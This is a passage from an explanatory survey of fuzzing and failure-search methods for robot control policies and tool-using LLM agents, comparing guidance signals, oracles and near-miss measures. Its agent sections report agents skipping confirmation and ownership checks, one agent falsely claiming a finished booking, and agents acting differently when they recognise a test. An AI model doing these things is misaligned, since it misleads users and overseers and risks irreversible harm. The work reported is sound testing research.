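The second method also picks some candidates near earlier failures. BehAVExplor doesn't do this, to avoid collecting variants of the same crash, whereas FATE-VLA relies on the distance term to limit such repeats.

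The researchers ran each method ten times on each model, with 200 tests per run. The table shows the median share of tests that failed:

| Model | Random | Diversity alone | Surrogate, sorted candidates | Surrogate, shifting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% | 62.8% |
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% | 59.6% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 68.8% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.0% | 97.5% |

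On GR00T-N1.6, a model from NVIDIA, the best surrogate method beat random sampling by 29.7 percentage points, finding about 131 failures in 200 tests compared with 71. The best gains were 23.3 points on EO-1 and 19.7 on π0. On OpenVLA, every method found failures in more than 95% of tests, and the best gain was 2.2 points.

Diversity alone added at most 1.5 points. Such a small gain is not very surprising, because if a policy fails in about a third of all scenes, tests spread evenly across them will also fail about a third of the time. Spreading tests evenly can help a tester find the first failure in a small cluster sooner, but it doesn't raise the share of tests that fail once failures are common.

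Kanwal and colleagues describe the GR00T result as a fall in the success rate from 64.4% to 34.7%. The rate fell because the search deliberately chose scenes where it predicted failure, not because the policy got worse. We can therefore learn little from the lower rate about how often the robot would fail in ordinary use.

They also tested whether the additional failures differed from one another. On GR00T-N1.6, failing runs covered 78.2% of the position cells under random sampling and 83.0% with sorted candidates. That gain is small for nearly twice as many failures, so many of the extra ones must have occurred in cells that random sampling would also have reached. Sorting also found failures for fewer of the seven objects, 84.8% compared with 95.7% for random sampling. The shifting score reached 97.1% and lost only 2.5 points of failure share, which seems a good trade for a team that wants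 to know everything the robot has trouble with.

FATE-VLA may work less well on a more reliable policy, because its surrogate needs failures to learn from. At a failure rate of 36%, the first failure usually arrives within three tests. At a rate of 0.5%, random sampling has a 37% chance of completing 200 tests without any failure. FATE-VLA would then rely for the whole run on diversity alone, which added almost nothing in this experiment. The experiment also used one easy task, seven objects and only a few scene settings, so the boundaries between success and failure may have been unusually simple to learn.

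### Choosing scenes from the training data

Another way to predict failure is to examine the policy's training data. *VLAMotor* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) starts with a pool of random scenes from VLATest and selects those in which the training data least supports the model's action. It compares scenes by the network's activations just before the network chooses an action, after it has combined the image with the instruction.

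For each candidate, the tool finds the nearest training examples and checks whether the human or scripted demonstrator did something similar to what the model now proposes. For models with continuous actions, the calculation is

support = Σ wⱼ × exp(−‖a − aⱼ‖² / γ) / Σ wⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(−dⱼ / τ)

The model proposes action a, training example j contains action aⱼ, and dⱼ is the distance between the current situation and the one in example j. The constants γ and τ set how quickly each term falls. Low support means high uncertainty. The tool ranks the scenes by uncertainty, selects the most uncertain ones up to the test budget, and replaces those that the network represents almost identically.

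The support score measures how much the model's action differs from those in the nearest demonstrations, which may be a good warning sign. It doesn't quite match the explanation Liao and colleagues give for the method, which is that scenes far from the training data are more likely to cause failures. Suppose a scene has two equally distant neighbours, one whose action matches the model's perfectly and one whose action is completely different, so the support is 0.5. If both neighbours were twice as far away, both weights would shrink by the same factor and the support would still be 0.5. A familiar scene and a strange one can therefore get the same score if the disagreement is the same.

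Across three models and four tasks, 1,108 of the 1,200 selected tests (92.3%) failed. The failure rate was lowest for moving one object to another (88.3%) and highest for putting one object on top of another (99.7%).

Failure rates this high could mean the scenes are unfair, but VLAMotor's selection of scenes doesn't seem to be the main cause of the failures. On OpenVLA and RT-1-X, 83.6% of VLATest's random scenes already ended in failure, and VLAMotor raised this to 90.4%. It increased coverage of object positions more, from 63.75% to 82.68%.

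The third model, π0.5, failed 385 of 400 selected tests, but this result could not be compared with random testing because VLATest doesn't support the model. A policy of the same name succeeded in 45 of 50 runs of Mensah and Kress-Gazit's two-mug task and in all 50 runs of their stove task. When a capable model fails almost everywhere, the cause may be something common to all the scenes, such as an unfamiliar camera position or robot, rather than the details the search selected.

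A better check of fairness is whether any controller could do the task with the same arm. VLAMotor's repair step replays failed scenes with pre-programmed skills, and each success shows that the scene was possible. Retrained models also passed 57% of a new set of scenes. So most scenes of this kind are probably hard but feasible, although poor simulation of contact could still cause some of the failures.

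### Injected faults and altered instructions

A tester can also break something on purpose. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, define eight faults for simulated robots:

| Where the fault occurs | What it does |
|---|---|
| Camera image | hides the target object |
| Instruction | leaves out the target, or swaps the roles of two objects or arms |
| Scene | shifts an object, or changes its friction |
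| Motor commands | overrides the gripper, or delays one arm |
| Handover | makes one arm release the object too early or too late |

Ordinary changes in lighting or layout test whether the robot still does its job. When a fault hides the target, failing the task may be reasonable, and it matters more whether the robot stays safe. EAST therefore records task success and safety separately. It also checks that the fault took effect and that the policy encountered it. For example, a change to the handover's timing tests nothing if the run ends before the handover.

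The team tested two policies on six tasks. One policy takes no written instruction and only one task involves a handover, so some faults did not apply, which left 74 valid combinations of task, policy and fault. EAST generated tests for all 74 in each of five repetitions and obtained valid evidence for 63. It exposed the policies to safety challenges about as often as random selection from the valid faults did, so its advantage was systematic coverage.

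EAST fixes its list of tests before the first run. This makes the tests easy to replay and compare, but EAST can't use a near miss to choose later tests. In that respect it resembles VLATest more than a coverage-guided fuzzer.

Instructions are convenient to search over because changing them doesn't require rebuilding the scene. Q-DIG, a system from 2026, searches over them directly. For the test to be fair, instructions that have become ambiguous or now ask for a different task must be rejected. Two researchers could check VLATest's short list of paraphrases by hand, but a search that generates thousands of instructions needs an automatic check. Otherwise it may find instructions that a person wouldn't understand either.

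### Runs that succeed for the wrong reasons

In 82 valid EAST runs, the robot completed its task but violated a safety rule, so an oracle that checks only the simulator's success flag would have passed all of them. In one run, an arm released an object before the receiving arm was ready, yet the run still met the success conditions.

The success flag usually depends on the final state of a few objects. For a pick-up task in VLATest, the robot must grasp the correct object and keep it raised by at least 2 centimetres for five consecutive frames. A robot that knocked over a glass on the way would still pass.

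Valle, Ali and colleagues (2026) give an example of a clumsy success in *MANGO*. The instruction is to put a bowl in a cabinet's bottom drawer and close it, and the oracle checks that the bowl is inside and the drawer is closed. In earlier work, they found many cases in which the robot dropped the object just outside the cabinet and then pushed it in by closing the door. These runs counted as successes because the final state was correct.

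End-state checks also give different failures the same "fail" label. A robot told to store a bottle in the fridge may fail to open the door, drop the bottle on the way, or try to put it in while the door is shut. A fuzzer designed to find varied failures can't tell from the label that these are three different problems, and a surrogate trained on these labels can't learn to distinguish them.

MANGO addresses this by using language models to write more detailed oracles. One model generates each piece, a second assesses it and a third judges the result, and they revise it in several rounds. The system first builds a library of small steps such as opening, picking and placing. It then writes a check for each step from functions that the simulator already provides, and finally breaks the instruction into steps:

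Open(fridge), Pick(bottle), Place(bottle, fridge), Close(fridge)

The run passes only if every step passes in an allowed order. The robot may move two independent objects in either order, but it has to pick up each one before placing it. If the robot has to place the bowl before closing the door, the cabinet trick should fail, because the bowl wasn't inside when the door began to close.

Valle and colleagues report that the generated oracles detect about as many failures as the hand-written ones and accurately locate the step that failed. Their main benefit is therefore that they help diagnose failures. They check only the steps implied by the instruction, so they would still miss a broken glass that the instruction didn't mention, or too much force on the bowl.

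Step-by-step oracles could also guide a search. Wang and colleagues recorded each stage of the pick-up task, and their models grasped the correct object in 23.3% of runs, lifted it in 15.7% and held it long enough in 12.8%. A run in which the robot lifts the object and then drops it is closer to success than one in which it never finds the object. When a policy usually succeeds, a search could look for scenes in which it completes fewer steps, or completes them only after several attempts. FATE-VLA used only the final pass-or-fail result.

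In metamorphic testing, the tester runs two related scenes and checks whether the results are related as expected, instead of defining success for each scene. If the cup moves 5 centimetres to the left, the point where the gripper closes should move left about the same distance. If the instruction changes only from "pick up the cup" to "lift the cup", the robot should still go for the cup. Tian and colleagues note that the method is useful when the correct outcome of a single run is hard to specify. Valle, Segura, Ali and Arrieta have applied it to VLAs to detect inconsistent behaviour, according to Kanwal and colleagues.

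DeepXplore used a similar idea when it compared several driving networks on the same image. Both approaches can miss consistent errors. If a robot squeezes the cup too hard in both scenes, the two runs match and the test passes. They can also raise false alarms, since an arm may have a good reason to approach from the other side once the cup has moved.

### Retraining on the failures

A failed run doesn't contain the correct movements, so a tester can't add it to the training data as it is. VLAMotor tries to turn it into a demonstration. A vision-language model examines the replayed failure and describes what went wrong, then chooses a sequence from 16 pre-programmed skills, such as finding the object again, changing the gripper's width or retrying the grasp. Standard motion-planning software converts the sequence into arm movements. If the new run passes the simulator's success check, the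 tool saves it as a training example. Otherwise the model receives feedback and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

Liao and colleagues combined these examples with the original training data and retrained all three models. The original models had passed 92 of 1,200 tests, and the retrained models passed 683 of 1,200 new tests, a gain of 49.25 percentage points.

This comparison may exaggerate the gain, because the two sets of tests were different and VLAMotor had picked the first to make the original models fail. Random scenes give a more cautious baseline. The original OpenVLA and RT-1-X passed 16.4% of random scenes, and their retrained versions passed 55.9% of the new tests. Unless the new tests were easier than random scenes, retraining raised these two models' pass rate by nearly 40 percentage points.

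The researchers also recreated 80 of the simulated scenes with real objects and a Franka arm. The original π0.5 failed in all 80, while the version retrained on simulated examples succeeded in 46. This comparison is fairer because both versions ran on the same scenes. The experiment is one of the few physical tests in this area, though RoboMD (2026) also includes a physical arm.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from finding failures. A model that fails all 80 tasks probably needs demonstrations with this arm and table, from any scene. Liao and colleagues compared the retrained models only with the originals. To isolate the value of the search, they also needed to retrain a copy on the same number of successful demonstrations from random scenes. If that copy did as well, it would have been better to spend the money for selecting difficult scenes on more demonstrations.

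The retrained models still failed 517 of the 1,200 simulated tests. The researchers inspected these failures and found that most involved problems such as jitter that pushed the object out of place, or erratic movements that made the camera lose sight of it. They attribute these problems to the models' architecture or original training, so further retraining on repaired examples may not remove them.

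## Finding failures in software agents that use tools

A tester can challenge a robot policy by moving a cup a few centimetres. A software agent works through text and tool calls, so there are no physical objects to move or positions to measure. To fuzz an agent, a tester needs other ways to tell whether two runs behaved differently and how close a run came to doing harm.

Both have to rely on the log of tool calls, because the conversation may not show what the agent did. For example, in *PROBE* (2026), an automated auditor trained to pose as a customer asked for a flight to a certain airport without giving an origin. The agent correctly asked for the origin, but it also called the flight-search tool without that required field, an error that appeared only in the log.

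### Coverage from tool calls

In *VeriGrey*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) explain that branch coverage works poorly for agents because the language model chooses which tool to use. A coding agent can read a file or overwrite it while running the same surrounding code. Their fuzzer therefore records the sequence of tools used in each run and keeps inputs that lead to new sequences. They report that it found clearly fewer failures when they switched this feedback off.

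A tester can measure coverage by individual tools, ordered pairs of tools, or whole sequences of calls. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines tool coverage as the number of tools used divided by the number available, so tests that use three of an agent's ten tools cover 30%. This measure soon reaches its maximum. Ten tools form 100 ordered pairs, which resemble AFL's edges, and a million possible sequences of six calls. If the fuzzer tracks whole sequences, a run that searches four times instead of three counts as new, so the fuzzer may keep almost every long run.

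Pairs are a reasonable compromise. *Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation* (2025) used them to guide a generator of test programs that call a series of software functions. The guided generator covered new pairs faster than a random one, and a language model that wrote programs without guidance covered fewer pairs than either.

None of these counts includes the arguments the agent passed to the tool, so deleting the customer's own record is counted the same as deleting a stranger's. A tester can add a rough label, such as "own record" or "someone else's", but has to guess in advance which differences matter, as when choosing grid cells for a robot arm.

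Some calls should also count more than others. *PROBE*'s auditor often got the agent to search for flights but rarely to book, change or cancel one. When the agent kept reporting that no flights were available, the auditor tried slight variations of the same request. A fuzzer that rewards every new sequence equally would give another failed search the same reward as the first cancellation. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) lists trajectory-based criteria for sufficient testing as an open problem.

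Ordinary branch coverage remains useful for the code around the model. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined branches in that code whose outcome depends on the model's output. Existing tests exercised every outcome for 38% of the branches that handle tool actions, but only 18% of those that depend on generated content.

### How FLARE works

*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies coverage guidance to applications in which several language-model agents work together. One such application, ShortsMaker, produces short videos. Agents acting as script writer, voice actor and graphic designer prepare the material, and a director agent assembles the video and ends the job. In one faulty configuration, no agent could speak twice in a row, so the director couldn't end the job after making the video, and the application got stuck in a loop.

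FLARE tests such an application in seven steps:

1. A language model reads the source code, including the agents' prompts, and writes a specification. It covers each agent's tasks and tools, how the agents depend on one another, and when the job should end.
2. A language model also lists the behaviours to cover. For each agent, these are its tasks and three kinds of misbehaviour: producing nothing for three turns, carrying on after the job is finished, and drifting away from its role. For the group, they are all the permitted speaking orders.
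3. FLARE creates seeds, each with a task description, settings for the models and a speaking order.
4. It picks a seed and mutates it. It can change one agent's temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, or switch that agent to another model family. It can also change the starting order if the application allows this.
5. It runs the application, and a language model matches the log against the list from step 2. Intra-agent coverage is the share of individual behaviours seen so far, and inter-agent coverage is the share of permitted speaking orders.
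6. If either figure has risen, FLARE becomes more likely to pick that seed and that type of mutation again. Otherwise, it becomes less likely to.
7. When the time is up, one model compares the logs with the specification and reports failures, and another checks the reports.

FLARE never mutates the user's request, because a different request would need a different specification of the correct result. All variety in the requests therefore comes from the starting seeds, most of which a language model writes.

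### What FLARE found

Hui and colleagues tested 16 small open-source applications, each with 80 to 550 lines of code. They compared FLARE with two fuzzers for ordinary Python programs and with LLM-Fuzzer, which mutates prompts. FLARE reached 96.9% inter-agent coverage and 91.1% intra-agent coverage, while the best baseline results were 87.4% and 90.1%. (The results table gives 91.4% for intra-agent coverage, which matches the average of its rows.)

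The paper gives two failure counts. The abstract reports 56 failures specific to multi-agent systems, whereas the introduction reports 61 plus five crashes. The detailed tables settle the matter:

| Type of failure | Number |
|---|---|
| An agent did its task wrongly | 25 |
| An agent misused or failed to use a tool | 16 |
| The application stopped too early or too late | 11 |
| Agents acted in the wrong order | 4 |
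| Crash | 5 |
| Total | 61 |

The first four rows add up to 56, so the introduction counts the crashes twice. In one of the 25 task failures, an agent told to analyse property listings in Rome processed data for Milan instead.

The baselines each found between two and six crashes and none of the other failures. They had no oracle that could detect a wrong answer, so this result is little evidence of how well FLARE searches. All the tools could detect crashes, and LLM-Fuzzer found six while FLARE found five.

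### How far to trust FLARE's coverage

Many of the applications are too simple for coverage to guide a search. When ShortsMaker uses a fixed speaking order, it has only one permitted path, so its inter-agent coverage can only be 0% or 100%, and one normal run reaches 100%. All four tools reached 100% in at least six of the 16 applications. FLARE's average lead is 9.5 percentage points, and about six of those come from a chess simulation in which it scored 100% and every baseline scored 0%.

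Intra-agent coverage distinguishes the tools even less. If we leave out the three kinds of misbehaviour, FLARE and LLM-Fuzzer both reach 100% on every application. The remaining points depend on making agents misbehave, so a reliable application could never reach full coverage, however thorough the testing.

A language model also writes the list of behaviours used as the denominator for coverage. If it splits a job into five tasks rather than two, the percentage changes even though the tests are the same. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro throughout FLARE, intra-agent coverage fell from 91.4% to 81.6%. That 9.8-point drop is more than seven times FLARE's lead over the best baseline. People checked the specifications and found 61 of 64 components correct, but the paper reports no similar check of the behaviour lists.

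The number of failures also depends on the model. FLARE reported 67 failures with Gemini and 56 with GPT-4.1, again excluding crashes. Hui and colleagues attribute the increase to Gemini's better reasoning, but some of the extra reports could be false alarms. The judges see only the first, middle and last sentences of long messages, and the paper doesn't report whether developers confirmed any of the failures.

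*LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) provides stronger evidence of this kind. It fuzzed software frameworks for building agents and found 40 new bugs, 30 of which developers confirmed. Its judge could read documentation, inspect the source code and run experiments, and 91% of the bugs it reported were real, compared with 29% for the best judge that only read the material it received. FLARE's judges also work only from the material they receive, although the figures don't transfer directly because framework bugs differ from agent mistakes.

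FLARE's mutations can switch an agent to another model. If the agent fails only after that switch, the application's users may never see the failure, though the test is still useful to a developer who plans to change models. The paper sorts failures by symptom and cause but does not identify which ones occur in the original configuration.

The paper also doesn't test whether coverage guidance helped, so its results are better evidence for FLARE's oracle than for its guidance. Testing the guidance would require running FLARE with the same mutations, budget and judges, but with fixed probabilities in step 6. Coverage fills up quickly in these applications, so that version might well find about as many failures.

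### Fuzzing an agent's memory

*When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares coverage-only guidance with a richer signal in tests of memory systems, which store facts from earlier conversations and retrieve a few for each new question. A stored fact can be correct and still cause a wrong answer. For example, if a user says she has moved from Chicago to Seattle but the system ranks the old record above the new one, the agent may still send her parcel to Chicago.

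The fuzzer, U-Fuzz, changes either the question or the memory. It can rephrase a question, ask about another stored fact, or ask about something the memory doesn't contain. It can also update or delete a stored fact, or change an unrelated one. Each change has a known expected effect on the answer, which gives U-Fuzz an oracle much like the metamorphic tests for robots. For example, a rephrased question should still get the same answer.

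The search signal has three parts:

- Coverage is the share of retrieved records that no earlier test in the round retrieved.
- Novelty is 1 if the ranked list of retrieved records is new, and 0 otherwise.
- Divergence measures how much the ranking changed after a rephrasing, with most weight on the top of the list.

U-Fuzz keeps a mutated test if its coverage is above zero or its novelty is 1. Any list that contains an unseen record is itself a new list, so novelty alone decides what U-Fuzz keeps. Coverage matters when U-Fuzz ranks the tests it has kept:

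priority = (coverage + novelty + divergence) / 3

For changes other than rephrasing, it leaves out divergence and divides by 2. Suppose a rephrased question retrieves only familiar records but in a new order, with a divergence of 0.6. The question's priority is (0 + 1 + 0.6)/3, or 0.53. A fuzzer guided only by coverage would discard the question, although a large change in ranking after a harmless rephrasing is a good warning sign.

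The researchers gave each method 8,000 runs on a benchmark of long conversations called LoCoMo. The table shows how many different failures each method found, averaged over three repetitions:

| Memory system | Random mutation | Language model without guidance | Coverage only | U-Fuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 27.7 | 45.3 |
| A-Mem | 21.7 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 73.3 |
| Graphiti | 18.7 | 27.3 | 30.3 | 62.0 |
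| MemOS | 15.0 | 26.0 | 30.0 | 53.7 |

U-Fuzz found 1.6 to 2.3 times as many failures as coverage-only guidance, although the two reached nearly the same share of the stored records (62% and 59% on Mem0, for example). On a second benchmark, with 4,000 runs, U-Fuzz found 1.5 to 2 times as many failures. A system that retrieves a record once may still miss it when the user words the question differently.

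Coverage-only guidance clearly beat random mutation, but it was only slightly better than a language model that chose its own tests without feedback. On Mem0 in the second benchmark, it found 25 failures and the language model found 26.

The signal may not fully explain U-Fuzz's lead, because U-Fuzz also follows a schedule that tries every applicable change on every available target before it generates extra variants. All the methods had the same seeds and budget, but it isn't clear whether the coverage-only version followed this schedule. In a cleaner test, Meng and colleagues removed one part of the signal at a time. They conclude that coverage mainly widened the search, while novelty and divergence helped it find different failures among records it had already reached.

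U-Fuzz can also work without seeing which records the system retrieved, by keeping tests whose answers differ enough in meaning from earlier answers. In 2,000 runs per method, this version still found more failures than random mutation or the unguided language model.

### Counting the safeguards that remain

U-Fuzz's signal describes how a memory system behaved, not how much harm a run nearly caused. For an agent with dangerous tools, one graded measure of how close a run came to an accident is the number of safeguards that would still have had to fail.

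Suppose a customer-service agent can delete customer records. A failure means permanently deleting the wrong person's record. Four safeguards can prevent it:

- The agent looks up the record and checks that it belongs to the customer.
- The agent asks the customer to confirm the deletion.
- The deletion tool refuses to delete a record with an open order.
- Staff can restore the record from a backup.

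The first two depend on the agent, and agents do skip them. In simulated customer-service conversations, *LEANGUARD* (2026) counted 338 calls that changed data without the customer's confirmation and 268 calls that acted on something the customer didn't own.

In the following invented runs, a customer always gives someone else's account number by mistake:

| Run | What happened | Safeguards left | Oracle |
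|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent looked up the record, noticed the mistake and stopped | 4 | pass |
| 2 | It skipped the lookup but asked for confirmation, and the customer noticed | 3 | pass |
| 3 | It skipped both, but the tool refused because of an open order | 2 | pass |
| 4 | It skipped both and there was no open order, but staff restored the record | 1 | pass |
| 5 | As in run 4, but the agent had earlier deleted the backups to free disk space | 0 | fail |

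The oracle gives the first four runs the same result, but the count falls steadily as the runs get closer to the failure. A fuzzer could keep run 3 and then try the same conversation with an account that has no open orders.

The arithmetic of the four-character program also applies to an agent with four safeguards. If each safeguard fails independently in one run out of ten, random sampling needs 10,000 runs on average before all four fail together, while a search that can defeat them one at a time needs about 40. The figure of 40 is optimistic for agents, because the same seed may not produce the same behaviour twice.

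### How the count differs from time-to-collision

Like time-to-collision (TTC), the count can rank runs that all passed. But TTC changes smoothly, so a small mutation often shows whether the search is moving in the right direction. The count has only five values here, so most mutations won't change it. It guides the search only when a mutation does change it, much as coverage in an ordinary program guides a fuzzer when an input reaches a new branch.

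The count also has no equivalent of closing speed. If the backups are missing while the agent is answering a question about opening hours, the count is 3 even though the agent isn't about to delete anything. In this respect it is closer to time headway, which measures how much room is left whether or not anyone is braking. A tester could count safeguards only when the agent calls the deletion tool, but then runs without that call would have no score.

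The safeguards aren't equally valuable either. Let qᵢ be the probability that safeguard i fails when needed. If failures are independent, a better margin is

margin = Σ −log₁₀ qᵢ, over the safeguards still standing

A confirmation question that fails one time in ten adds 1 to the margin, and a backup that fails one time in 1,000 adds 3. Losing the backup therefore lowers the margin three times as much as losing the question, whereas in a simple count of safeguards both losses are equal.

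However, safeguards often fail together. Suppose two customers are both called J. Smith. The agent looks up the wrong customer's account, sees a matching name and asks, "Shall I delete J. Smith's account?" The customer says yes. The agent has performed both checks, so the count includes them, but neither prevents it from deleting the wrong account. The count can stay high until just before the accident, as TTC does when one car closely follows another at the same speed.

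### Published near-miss measures

The closest published work to the safeguard count is *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026), which looks for runs in which an agent skipped a required check but still got the right result. For example, a customer asks to cancel a flight and says she booked it that morning. The airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking, so the agent cancels without looking up the booking date. She was telling the truth, so the database ends up in the correct state and the run passes the benchmark.

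To detect such cases, a language model turns the company's written rules into guard code for each tool that changes data. After a run, the detector replays the guard code for each call to one of these tools. Whenever the code needs to look something up, the detector checks whether the agent made that lookup, or one that gives the same information, before the call. If the agent did not, the call is a near miss.

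The researchers tested six models on a version of an airline benchmark that Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) corrected in *SABER*. Near misses occurred in 8% to 17% of the runs that changed data. The detector also needs checking, because its accuracy depended on which model wrote its search code. When one model wrote the code, the detector agreed perfectly with a researcher's labels on about 400 runs. When another did, it reported near misses in 17% to 20% of runs instead of 7%, mostly because of false alarms.

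For a fuzzer, this measure has an advantage over TTC because it identifies which fact the agent didn't check. In the cancellation example, the fuzzer can change the booking date in the database to last week and keep the conversation the same. If the agent behaves the same way, it breaks the rule. Rabinovich and colleagues use the measure only to evaluate finished runs, so nobody has yet shown that it improves a search.

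Skipped checks seem to be the right thing to look for. In *MANTRA* (2026), missing tool calls accounted for 76% of agents' failures to follow written procedures, and calls in the wrong order accounted for only 2%. Most of the frequently skipped calls were lookups, such as checking an order or a flight's status before changing it.

However, some rule violations don't bring an agent closer to harm. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with perfect outcome scores. In 128 of 140 runs by a Claude model, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which the rules forbade. A fuzzer that counted every violation equally would fill its queue with examples of this one.

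The measure can also stop working without any obvious sign. *PolicyGuide* (2026) applied it to individual calls and found that an ordinary agent had skipped a required lookup in 25% of successful data-changing calls for an airline and 48% for a retailer. For a telecoms company, every system scored 0%. According to the paper, the check had saturated there, so the zeros don't show that the agents followed the procedure equally well, and they would give a fuzzer no guidance.

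### Predicting a violation within the next few steps

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) comes closer to TTC by estimating the chance of a violation within a given number of steps. It records the most sensitive data an agent has read, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules turn this record into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. Sending something out irreversibly after reading sensitive data counts as a violation.

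From 285 simulated runs, they estimated how often each level follows each other level. These probabilities form a matrix P, and the chance of going from level i to a violation within h steps is

[Pʰ] from i to violated

From the critical level, the chance of a violation is about 7% per step, or roughly 30% over five steps (1 − 0.93⁵), compared with 46% from the mild level. The mild level is more dangerous overall because it occurs mostly in communication tasks, where all 100 runs ended in a violation. Within a single type of task, the higher levels are riskier, as expected. A fuzzer should therefore compare a run with its parent, which had the same task, rather than with runs of other tasks.

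In 72 new runs, a monitor based on the estimates flagged 36 of 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps early, and raised false alarms in four of 34 safe runs. But the labels don't depend on what the agent sent. If an agent reads private data, removes it and emails a harmless summary, the run still counts as a violation. A fuzzer guided by these labels would collect many such runs.

Another approach is to score an agent across many possible runs of a task instead of scoring a single run. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) examines the runs that a model is reasonably likely to produce and calculates what share of their combined probability belongs to safe runs. A fuzzer could favor a task that scores 0.90 over one that scores 0.98, but calculating each score requires simulating many possible runs.

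*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Faults usually occurred early, and in most runs the log already contained enough evidence to stop the agents, but nothing acted on it.

### Contained tools and recognised tests

Fuzzing the customer-service agent means trying to make it delete the wrong record, so the tester can't connect it to the real database. The agent needs a copy of the database, a mail tool that delivers nothing, and a machine that can't reach outside services. The tester also has to restore everything after each run, or a deletion in one test will change the next. For this reason, U-Fuzz starts the original test and its mutation from separate copies of the memory.

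*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a flight-booking test on a live service in which the agent twice claimed to see a page it hadn't looked at. The agent then created two real Google Calendar events for flights marked "confirmed", although the booking was incomplete, and told the user that everything was done. The calendar events are easy to delete, but the same mistake with a live payment or deletion tool could do lasting damage. The paper recommends judging a run by the state of the tools and the things the agent created, not just by what the agent reports.

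A drawback of containment is that a model may recognise the test and act differently. A customer named "Test User 7", an empty mailbox or a deletion tool that replies instantly could reveal the test. The model may then be more careful, in which case the fuzzer will miss failures that would occur in real use, or it may assume that nothing is real and delete records it would otherwise leave alone.

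A guided search can make this worse. An agent that recognises a test may call its tools in an unusual order, which the fuzzer will count as new behaviour. The fuzzer keeps that input and generates more like it, so the queue fills with scenarios that look artificial. One safeguard is to rerun a sample of the failures with realistic names, histories and delays. If many of the failures disappear, the search has partly been finding reactions to the test environment.

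## Does guided search find more failures than random sampling?

Most fuzzers for learned systems beat random sampling in their own designers' experiments. Independent comparisons are less favourable, especially to coverage. The case for guiding a search depends on four premises:

1. Failures cluster, so a scenario close to a failure is more likely than average to fail too.
2. The signal that guides the search gets stronger near those clusters.
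3. Mutation makes changes small enough to stay near a promising scenario.
4. Computing the signal costs less time than it saves in wasted tests.

If one of them is false, a guided search may do no better than drawing scenarios at random.

### What the premises require

Clustered failures and small mutations help the search only when they occur together. Suppose a scenario has two parameters, and failures fill one square patch that covers 0.5% of all combinations and is about 7% as wide as each parameter's range. If a seed lies on the edge of the patch, a mutation that moves each parameter by up to 1% of its range will land inside about half the time, which is 100 times the random rate. If the same failures were instead scattered over 10,000 tiny squares, each 0.07% as wide as the range, the same mutation would almost always leave the square it started from, and its chance of producing a failure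 would drop to roughly 0.5%.

Testers usually assume that failures cluster among similar inputs. *AIM* (2024), a paper on choosing inputs for security tests, gives this as the intuition behind adaptive random testing, which added almost nothing by itself in FATE-VLA's robot experiments. There is some evidence that searching near dangerous scenarios helps. PAFOT, a driving fuzzer that makes small changes around high-risk cases, did better than both AV-Fuzzer and random testing in the CARLA simulator, according to *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025).

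The cost premise reduces to a simple inequality. Let p be the share of random tests that fail and q the share of guided tests that fail. A test takes t seconds to simulate, and the guidance adds c seconds. In the same total time, the guided search finds more failures if

q/(t + c) > p/t, or equivalently q/p > 1 + c/t

MDPFuzz, the fuzzer that treats low-density runs as new, needs about a quarter of a second to compute a run's density. If a simulated drive takes 20 seconds, guided search finds failures faster than random sampling once it makes tests fail a little over 1% more often. If a simulation takes a tenth of a second, guidance has to make tests fail 3.5 times as often just to match random sampling. *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants* (2020) reports a similar, older result for ordinary software, in which random testing becomes more efficient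 once the program exceeds a certain size. *A Review on the Process of Automated Software Testing* (2022) describes a compromise that starts with random tests and later switches to a systematic method.

### The replication of MDPFuzz

The most careful test of coverage guidance for learned policies is a replication of MDPFuzz. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) rewrote the fuzzer from its published description. They compared the full MDPFuzz with random sampling and with a version that doesn't use coverage. The full MDPFuzz keeps seeds that are novel or lead to a lower reward, while the coverage-free version keeps only those that lead to a lower reward.

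Both fuzzers shift each seed's starting state slightly, run the policy again and measure how much the reward changes. They mutate a seed more often when its reward changes more.

Four of the seven tasks came from the original study: aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), driving in CARLA, a two-legged walking robot, and a game in which several agents must reach landmarks without colliding. The replication added balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and driving a taxi around a grid. Each method had 5,000 tests per task, which for the fuzzers included the 1,000 random samples they start with. Mazouni and Gotlieb repeated each experiment five times, or three times for CARLA, and reported medians.

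Both fuzzers found more failures than random sampling on six of the seven tasks and matched it on the spacecraft task. The coverage-free version found at least as many failures as the full version on every task, including 175% more on ACAS Xu and 33% more on CARLA. The ACAS Xu results varied widely between repeats, so 175% is a rough figure.

Computing coverage more than doubled the total running time on every task except CARLA, where each drive takes so long that the calculation hardly matters. But when the limit was 5,000 tests, MDPFuzz's slowness didn't count against it, and it still failed to beat the simpler version. Slowness was therefore not its only problem, as the density signal also didn't lead the search towards failures.

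One likely reason is that every seed kept for novelty leaves fewer mutations for seeds that had already lowered the reward. Adding novelty also reduced the total number of violations in BehAVExplor's driving experiment, although it increased the number of distinct violations.

The signal was also crude. Most of the densities were close to either zero or infinity, and changing the threshold from 0.01 to 0.1 or 1 made little difference. Multiplying a long series of numbers tends to produce such extremes. A factor of 0.9 at each of 100 steps gives 0.00003, and a factor of 1.1 gives nearly 14,000, so any sensible threshold puts slightly unusual runs and very unusual ones on the same side. Mazouni and Gotlieb also tried 20 combinations of the other two settings and found none that was best across the tasks.

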